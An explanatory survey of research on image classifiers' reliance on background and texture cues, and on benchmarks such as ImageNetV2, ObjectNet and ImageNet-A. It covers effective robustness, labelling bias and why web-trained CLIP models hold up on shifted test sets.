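Relabelling also helps explain why the labels and the model disagree. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) trace disagreements in text annotation to the model, unclear labelling rules or inconsistent reference labels. They then revise the rules and test the revision on documents they have not yet used. An unclear rule, such as one that doesn't say whether to box each carrot in a pile, can affect thousands of items, and correcting a few of them would leave the rule unclear.

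When comparing several models, the tester needs to score them all on the same relabelled items, because correcting only the items that one model got wrong would give that model an advantage. The tester should report each model's score under both the original and the corrected labels, using the same predictions. The original score allows comparison with published results, and the corrected score is a better estimate of how often the model is right. The tester should also report how many items the annotators could not agree on, and whether matching any one of several valid labels counted as correct.

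## Finding out which cues an image classifier uses

A classifier's accuracy on a labeled dataset shows how often it is right, but not which parts of an image led to its answers. It may answer "cow" because of the animal or because of the grass around it. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but is not what the label refers to.

### How a shortcut stays hidden

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. In both the training set and the standard test set, 95% of the cows stand on grass, 95% of the camels stand on sand, and the rest have the opposite background. One classifier uses only the ground and scores 95%. Another uses only the animal, misclassifies 5% of photographs regardless of background, and also scores 95%. On photographs from a farm that keeps equal numbers of both animals on grass, the first classifier labels every camel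 "cow" and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the second still scores 95%.

Training could produce either classifier, because it only adjusts a model until its answers match the labels, and both cues match the labels equally well. The first classifier gets all of the 5% of test photographs with the unusual background wrong, so its errors on those photographs would distinguish it from the second. But ImageNet's labels do not record backgrounds, so a tester has to find or make photographs that show the object against an unusual background.

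### Swapping and removing backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made such pictures by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Their test, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle. In one version the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in another from a random class. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a mismatched background.

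A ResNet-50, a common network at the time, scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Of the 20 points lost between the original photographs and random backgrounds, 14 were lost even when the new background came from the same class, which leaves 6 for the mismatch. Comparing only the first and last scores would therefore overstate the effect of the mismatch. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points for five models trained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine broad classes.

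Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still predicted the object's class correctly about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would mislead a classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made it predict the background's class. That figure is much higher than the gaps above because an object counts if any one of the many backgrounds tried misleads the classifier.

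These results are for models from 2020. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large CLIP model, which OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, scores 91.9% on the version with random backgrounds. With only nine classes, the test no longer separates strong models well.

A newer test keeps all 1,000 classes and varies how well the background fits the object. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 validation photographs, filled the holes with image-editing software and pasted in objects from 918 classes. To measure the mismatch, they ranked classes by how similarly ten ImageNet classifiers represent them. In a scene that originally showed a small bird, a piece of furniture would be a more distant match than another small bird.

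Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 models they tested, which ranged from older convolutional networks to CLIP. It was 9 to 19 points lower on the most distant pairings than on the closest. Replacing the object's natural background with plain black, white or noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Six representative models also identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Models newer than those Xiao and colleagues tested therefore still depend on backgrounds.

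The ranking of backgrounds comes from classifiers much like the ones under test, which could make the result circular. Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with rankings based on independently trained image models, but not with distances from WordNet or CLIP's text representations. The decline therefore applies to visual similarity between classes and may not hold for every scene that a person would call unlikely. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which more often showed human surroundings than nature.

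Some errors occurred even though the model had detected the object. In a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small patches, many patches sometimes supported the right class while the final answer was wrong. Giving those patches more influence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though on the same images that Bersch and colleagues used to develop the method.

### Shape against texture

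The surface of an object can be a shortcut too. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 such images to people and to networks, with 16 possible answers. "Cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer, and the score left out everything else:

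shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached a shape bias of 81%. But it scored 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, so it had lost some useful evidence along with the texture.

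Recent work casts doubt on the conclusion many later studies drew from this experiment, that networks recognise texture where people recognise shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the method spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape filled only part of it. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the first objection by removing the texture from the background. This raised the shape bias of ordinary models about as much as training on repainted images had.

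The formula can mislead because it ignores answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. Shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so three quarters matched neither. With a restricted list, the shares were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, these averages correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list.

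Burgert and colleagues therefore stopped setting cues against each other and removed them one at a time. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept:

- When they smoothed away the texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80%.
- When they cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline, it kept 83%.
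- When they used a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears, it kept 28%.

People kept 76% with the finer grid. The older network thus depended most on the shapes of small parts. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% and the newer ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, so training rather than design accounted for much of the older network's weakness. The 28% may overstate that weakness, because shuffling also creates edges that ordinary photographs don't contain. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the 800 images with high confidence, so they are not a typical sample.

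Training with language may also change which cues a model uses. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that it shifted image models from texture towards shape when tested on images in which the two conflict. These images were built from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This shift can come from better use of shape, worse use of texture or both, so testers should report accuracy on each cue separately.

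A model and a person may use different cues even when they are equally accurate. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and shape-texture conflicts. The best models matched or beat the people on most sets, although the people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. But the models tended to misclassify the same images as one another, and different images from the people.

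### The same animals on different backgrounds

Unedited photographs avoid the artefacts of cutting and pasting. To build the CounterAnimal dataset for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They discarded unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the photographs. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "common" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "uncommon" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

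| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | 400 million captioned images | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captioned images | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Filtered captioned images | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
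| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to these backgrounds. Among networks of the same design, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 does drop less, by 10 points compared with 14 to 21 for the CLIP versions. But the researchers chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, and models with similar training tend to fail on similar images. A test built from the failures of a ResNet-50 might well favour CLIP. The first row exaggerates the problem further because it measures the drop on the same photographs used to select the backgrounds.

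Rubinstein and colleagues checked how much of the drop comes from the background. They cut out the animals, placed them on plain grey and ran a large CLIP model on both groups. The gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. The uncommon photographs are apparently harder in other ways. For example, a vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be hunched behind branches. Testers who compare natural photographs therefore need a check like this before they attribute the drop to the background.

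CLIP did better in other tests. *From What to How* (2025) found it more resistant to misleading visual cues than simple classifiers trained on labels, but worse at handling ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and text in the image. Wang and colleagues also tested two early multimodal models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, whose scores dropped by 8 and 10 points when choosing among 20 classes. Both models date from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

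An average over 45 animals can also hide a large drop in accuracy for one of them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that the same classes tended to have the largest drops when the usual cues were missing, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. Someone whose classifier must recognise ten kinds of object should therefore test it on all ten, starting with those on which other models have failed.

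### Crops, toys and drawings

ReImageNet adds boxes to the validation images, which lets researchers test current models on objects without their surroundings. Volkov and colleagues cut out 96,051 objects along their boxes and had models classify each crop. In the table, "largest" means one crop per image, taken from its largest box. An expanded crop extends in all directions as far as it can without touching another labelled object.

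| Model | Whole image | All tight crops | Largest | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (multimodal) | 75.41 | 59.68 | 69.76 | 65.78 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 89.00 | 71.41 | 82.21 | 78.87 |
| DINOv3 | 87.75 | 55.44 | 78.46 | 74.41 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.31 | 63.74 | 79.57 | 76.67 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.53 | 59.12 | 79.49 | 77.28 |
| EVA-02 | 91.43 | 57.95 | 80.64 | 77.81 |

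The supervised models in the last three rows lose 25 to 33 points on tight crops, while Gemma 4, the only multimodal large language model in this test, loses 16. EVA-02 leads Gemma 4 by 16 points on whole images but scores slightly below it on tight crops.

Only part of these losses comes from missing context. The average crop covers a third of the image, and many are much smaller, so the model receives an enlarged, blurry picture. Scoring is also stricter, because a model may name any valid object in a whole image but must name the boxed object in a crop. Using only the largest crop from each image reduces the size problem, and the losses shrink to between 9 and 11 points for the supervised models and to 6 for Gemma 4.

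The expanded crops cover 82% of the image on average, so they contain most of the original context. Scores on them are still 10 to 14 points lower than on whole images, which suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from stricter scoring and harder objects. Scores are 6 to 20 points higher than on the tight crops, which Volkov and colleagues take as evidence that context helps. However, the expanded set has only 38,628 objects because it leaves out any whose box overlaps another, so some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult objects, such as a partly covered shirt.

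A cleaner experiment would use the same objects throughout, all above a minimum size, say 200 pixels on the shorter side. The tester would run the classifier on each object in its original photograph, on a plain background at the same scale, and as a tight crop. Comparing the first two scores would show the effect of context, and comparing the last two would show the effect of enlarging the object.

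ReImageNet also marks toys, drawings and other representations, which keep an object's shape but often change its texture and surroundings. On the 410 images that have one valid label and show a representation, accuracy is lower than on all single-label images by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2, 4.2 points for EVA-02 and 1.3 to 2.3 points for three multimodal models. The margin of error with 410 images is about 4 points, so the multimodal models' lower accuracy may be due to chance. EVA-02 still has the highest accuracy on these images, at 87.3%, against 75.6% for GPT-5.4. The mix of classes also differs between the two groups. For example, every picture of a triceratops is a representation, so a model trained on ImageNet has learned that class entirely from representations.

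A further 284 images show objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture. On these images, the multimodal models score 9 to 16 points above their average, and EfficientNetV2 scores 7 points below its own. Reading the text helps here, but it can mislead a model when the text is wrong, as on a jar of salt labelled "sugar".

### When relying on context is a fault

Context is often legitimate evidence. Volkov and colleagues give the example of two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, a festival crowd suggests body paint, and in the other, a beach and a sun hat suggest sunscreen. Without the surroundings, it would be unclear what the cream is in either picture. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people also use backgrounds to recognise things, and note that a background may be necessary if the object is blurred or distorted. A classifier that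 ignored all context would do worse on such pictures.

The useful cues also depend on the field. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests in other fields and found that models for medical images relied mostly on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. A high shape bias would therefore be a doubtful goal for either kind of model.

Whether context helps depends on how often it indicates the right answer in the setting where the model is used. In the cows and camels example, suppose the animal is too blurred to identify in 20% of photographs. A classifier that guesses on these gets half of them right. If the background matches the animal at the usual rate of 95%, a classifier that uses the background gets 95% of them right, which adds 9 points to its overall accuracy. If the background matches only half the time, the classifier gains nothing over guessing,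 and if it matches 5% of the time, the classifier loses 9 points.

Reliance on context becomes a fault when the link between an object and its usual setting breaks in use. The setting may change, as when a farm moves its camels to pasture. The important cases may also be the unusual ones, such as a cow on a motorway, which a driver-assistance system has to recognise. Someone can also break the link deliberately, for example by photographing a banned item against a harmless background to get it past a filter.

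A tester can check for this by listing the settings where the model will be used and collecting photographs of each class in every setting, including rare ones. The photographs should be similar in object size, pose and lighting, so that the comparison does not repeat CounterAnimal's problem. With about 400 photographs per class and setting, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points. If accuracy drops by much more than that in a setting where the model will be used, that is a reason to retrain it on more varied backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained on randomly swapped backgrounds, accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds rose by 17 points, but accuracy on the original photographs fell somewhat.

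## Testing image classifiers on newly collected images

ImageNet-9 and the cue-removal tests alter existing photographs. Researchers have also gathered new pictures of ImageNet's classes and run existing classifiers on them without further training. Five of these test sets appear in most papers on robustness. Each differs from ImageNet in its own way, so a 10-point drop in accuracy means something different on each.

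### How researchers built the test sets

ImageNetV2 is meant to differ as little as possible from the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process to see whether classifiers would keep their scores on new images. They searched Flickr for images uploaded around the same years as the originals, had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers review each one, and chose ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. They also repeated the process for CIFAR-10, drawing 2,000 new images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

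ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs of objects with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. For example, a chair might be photographed from above while lying on its side. Only 113 of ObjectNet's classes match ImageNet classes, so ImageNet models are tested on the 18,574 images in those classes.

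*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that a classifier got wrong. The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that confusing them would be a serious mistake, and downloaded candidate images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of every image. If either version labelled any crop correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence, the researchers discarded the image. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, and picked the final 7,500 images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the classifiers left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers selected 80 of those. Nobody altered the pictures, so they are not adversarial inputs in the usual sense,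 despite the paper's title.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other depictions, often called renditions. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, including paintings, sculptures, cartoons and origami, across 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 drawings covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The table compares early results for classifiers trained on ImageNet with the scores of three models trained on web data, none of which was trained specifically on ImageNet's labels. The figures for the smallest CLIP model come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), and those for the next size up come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). CoCa, the third model, is a much larger Google model from 2022.

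| Test set | Early result for ImageNet-trained models | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | – | 63.4 | 66.7 | 86.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 11 to 14 points below ImageNet | 56.0 | 60.9 | 80.7 |
| ObjectNet | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 44.1 | – | 82.7 |
| ImageNet-A | About 2% (DenseNet-121) | 31.4 | 47.9 | 90.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 57.8% (best without extra data, 2020) | 69.2 | 74.0 | 96.5 |
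| ImageNet-Sketch | About 14% for a model with 68% on ImageNet | 42.3 | 46.1 | 77.6 |

Large models therefore no longer show the early drops. CoCa's 90.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A matches the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, and is close to the maximum of about 94% that wrong labels may allow. Small models, which many cameras and phones run, are still far below these levels.

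The rows are not directly comparable, because classifiers choose among only 200 classes on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on ImageNet's own pictures of the ImageNet-A classes, so that score is the right baseline for measuring a drop on ImageNet-A, rather than their score on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that does well on ImageNet usually does well on the new images too. Recht and colleagues found that the two scores lie almost exactly on a line:

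ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

A ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2, close to the 66.7% predicted by the fitted line. The line for CIFAR-10 was steeper, with a slope of 1.69. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5% on the new images, while a method from before neural networks became standard fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

If someone invents a new training method and its score on ImageNetV2 rises by 3 points, the method may have made the model more robust, or simply better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

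ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted-set accuracy of ordinary models with the same acc₁. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

They give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. If the shifted set is ImageNetV2, the line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for the first model, so its effective robustness is +6.4 points. The line predicts 79.7% for the second, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points. The second model is still one point more accurate on the new images, which makes it the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on them. But the first has some robustness that ordinary training does not provide, and this might be worth combining with a more accurate network.

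Subtracting one score from the other is a poor substitute for this calculation. Recht and colleagues illustrate why with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, s. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making the images harder on average, with the same spread, subtracts the same amount from the expression in brackets for every classifier. If that amount is 0.3, a classifier with 76% accuracy falls to 66% and one with 90% falls to 84%. The drops are 10 points and 6 points, although both classifiers met the same change and neither has any special resistance to it. For this reason Taori and colleagues fit their line on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, so their figures differ a little from those in the example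 above.

A method can also raise effective robustness while lowering acc₂. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the change in acc₂ compared with the same network trained without the method. They tested models on short video clips, counting a clip as wrong if the model failed on any of about 20 neighbouring frames. On one of the two video sets, networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5, so they got fewer clips right than the ordinary networks.

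Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not rise linearly with accuracy on ImageNet. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance (0.5% with 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes at ResNet-50's accuracy because ResNet-50 was used to select the images.

### Whether synthetic robustness carries over to new photographs

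Adding noise or blur to existing images is far easier than collecting new ones. Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to such synthetic changes predicts robustness to new images, using 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. The synthetic conditions included image corruptions, adversarial changes and repainted images, and the natural ones included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames.

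Robustness to corruptions and adversarial changes carried over little or not at all to new photographs. Among models with non-standard training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. Performance on some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did, but training a model on those corruptions did not make it substantially more robust to the photographs.

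Training on extra data was the only intervention that improved robustness on several natural test sets, and it did not do so reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

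Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, viewed synthetic changes more favourably. They introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment, a method that distorts training images by passing them through other neural networks. Training on synthetic distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-R and on photographs with real blur. A model trained with DeepAugment and other distortions outperformed one pretrained on 1,000 times as much labelled data. The researchers concluded that synthetic tests are worth running, although no method they tried helped on every kind of shift.

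The two results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Taori and colleagues ran the DeepAugment models through their own analysis and confirmed the gain on ImageNet-R, where DeepAugment combined with a second distortion method had an effective robustness of 11.2 points and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7. They dispute whether such gains extend to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A plausible reason for the difference is that heavy distortion, like the repainted training images of Geirhos and colleagues, makes a network rely less on texture, which helps with cartoons and sculptures. A chair photographed from above has its ordinary texture but an unfamiliar outline, and distorting the pixels of upright chairs doesn't train a network to recognize that outline. So a tester can expect synthetic training to help only when the distortions resemble the changes in the images the model will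 be used on, and needs a natural test set to check whether it helps.

### Why scores fell on ImageNetV2

The drop of 11 to 14 points in accuracy on images collected by the same procedure surprised many researchers. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point at most. One suspected cause was that a decade of tuning had overfitted models to the 50,000 validation images, but Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than older models, and the ranking hardly changed.

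The researchers looked instead at each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who say that it shows the class in question. They made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different selection rule for each, and checked all three by hand for wrong labels.

| How the ten images per class were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
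|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet. Researchers now call the first version ImageNetV2. ImageNet's own validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, so ImageNetV2 should have been, if anything, slightly easier.

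*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the new test set was harder because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Suppose there are two kinds of image, clear ones that 90% of all workers would select and doubtful ones that 50% would. ImageNet has already been filtered, so say 80% of its images are clear, compared with 20% of the new candidates. Now take one image from each source that eight of ten workers selected. The ImageNet image is almost certainly clear, and the expected share of all workers who would select it is 88%. The candidate is about as likely to be doubtful as clear, and its expected share is 71%, so images from the new source are harder on average even when their measured scores are the same. If 32 of 40 workers had selected each image, the expected shares would be almost the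 same.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher in the earlier measurement. Unlike the earlier workers, these had passed a reliability check, which probably explains why both figures are higher than before. The bias was also present in the original data. When the researchers repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

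Reweighting the ImageNetV2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies gives an estimate of how much of the drop came from this bias. With frequencies calculated directly from the 40 workers' answers, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty answers still give a noisy estimate of each frequency, and correcting for that noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points with one statistical method and 3.6 (±1.5) with another.

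This settles most of the dispute about ImageNetV2 and leaves both papers partly right. Recht and colleagues correctly said that the new images were harder, and Engstrom and colleagues found out how the harder images got in. The classifiers' failures are real and seem to be peculiar to machines, since Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on the original and new images. But most of the 12-point drop reflects sensitivity to less typical images rather than an inability to classify a second sample of the same kind.

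Several things could explain the last 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, and the correction doesn't account for this. Two groups of workers, years apart, approved ImageNet's images, while only the later group approved ImageNetV2's. ImageNetV2 also seems to have more wrong labels than ImageNet, though the reweighting accounts for part of that because workers seldom select a mislabelled picture. The photographs themselves may differ, or the models may have overfitted somewhat after all. The correction weakens the argument against overfitting because it lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy.

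### The jump made by web-trained models

In 2021 OpenAI compared its largest CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A the ResNet-101 scored 2.7% and CLIP scored 77.1%. Part of that gap comes from how ImageNet-A was made, since a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network used to select its images. But CLIP was also well ahead on the other four sets, which had not been filtered with a classifier.

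The smaller CLIP models show the same pattern. ViT-B/32 scores 63.4% on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues' line would put a model with that score at 50.2% on ImageNetV2, but ViT-B/32 gets 56.0%. This effective robustness of 5.8 points is more than twice the best that Taori and colleagues had found from extra data. On ImageNet-Sketch, the advantage is nearly 30 points.

Web-trained models can be robust in different ways, however. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and a ViT-B/32 trained on it matches OpenAI's version on ImageNet to within half a point. The LAION model scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch but 10 points lower on ImageNet-A. Both models have the same design and were trained on about the same amount of data, so the differences probably come from the images in each collection.

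Comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on web data may be unfair on these test sets. ImageNet contains few drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained on it. The web is full of drawings, and a web-trained model's training data may include similar pictures or the test images themselves. An earlier version of the 2023 paper reports the number of near-copies. Of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 have a near-copy in LAION-400M, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. The figures are 297 and 104 for ImageNet-R and 24 and 10 for ImageNetV2, while ObjectNet has none in either. Near-copies alone cannot explain much of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if CLIP got all 1,553 sketches right only because near-copies were in its training data, that would add only about 3 percentage points to its accuracy.

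Training images that only resemble test images are much more common than copies of them, and could matter more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with a near-copy in LAION-400M and 35% of those with no close counterpart.

### Retraining CLIP without the similar images

To test the objection directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images similar to the test images and retrained CLIP from scratch. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they used another CLIP model to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than this one. As a result, no test image had a closer match in the new training data than in ImageNet's training set alone.

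| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | – | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 59.70 | 43.99 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 59.52 | 44.12 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 59.60 | 45.08 |
| Without images close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 58.61 | 44.39 |

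The second row is the most informative. Accuracy on sketches fell by 5.4 points, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet score would get only about 14% of the sketches right, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained. Removing the similar images made almost no difference on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images could not be the main reason for CLIP's performance.

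The paper points out a limitation of the experiment. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, cars and teapots in the training data. A model could learn from those how drawings generally depict objects and combine that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs.

A year later, some of the same researchers set out to remove all renditions, whatever they depicted, in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images that kept fine surface texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on these labels and set them so that at least 98% of the images assigned to the natural group, and at least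 98% of those assigned to the rendition group, belonged there. This meant leaving out many usable images.

The classifiers found at least 16 million renditions among the 200 million LAION images, or 8%, compared with 0.4% in ImageNet's training set. They also found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection from 2023, because the earlier experiment had removed only the closest drawings and left more than ten million others.

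The researchers then trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on four collections of 57 million images each. They removed stray photographs from the rendition test sets and stray drawings from the photographic ones, and averaged the scores over five photographic and seven rendition sets. The twelve sets included the five ImageNet-based sets described here and several from DomainNet, a collection sorted by visual style.

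| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. When the researchers repeated the comparison with collections of 4 to 45 million images, the ratio between the first row and the last stayed at around 0.4 on most rendition sets, so more photographs do not seem to make up for missing renditions. The model trained on natural images came much closer to ordinary ImageNet classifiers in effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

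This overturns the main conclusion of the 2023 paper for drawings, but not for photographs. The model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on all of LAION. Renditions contributed nothing to CLIP's gain on photographs, and near-copies contributed very little. The most likely explanation is that the training photographs cover more viewpoints, places and cameras than ImageNet does, though neither experiment isolates this factor. For example, LAION must contain many images of chairs seen from above, but nobody has yet trained a model with those images removed.

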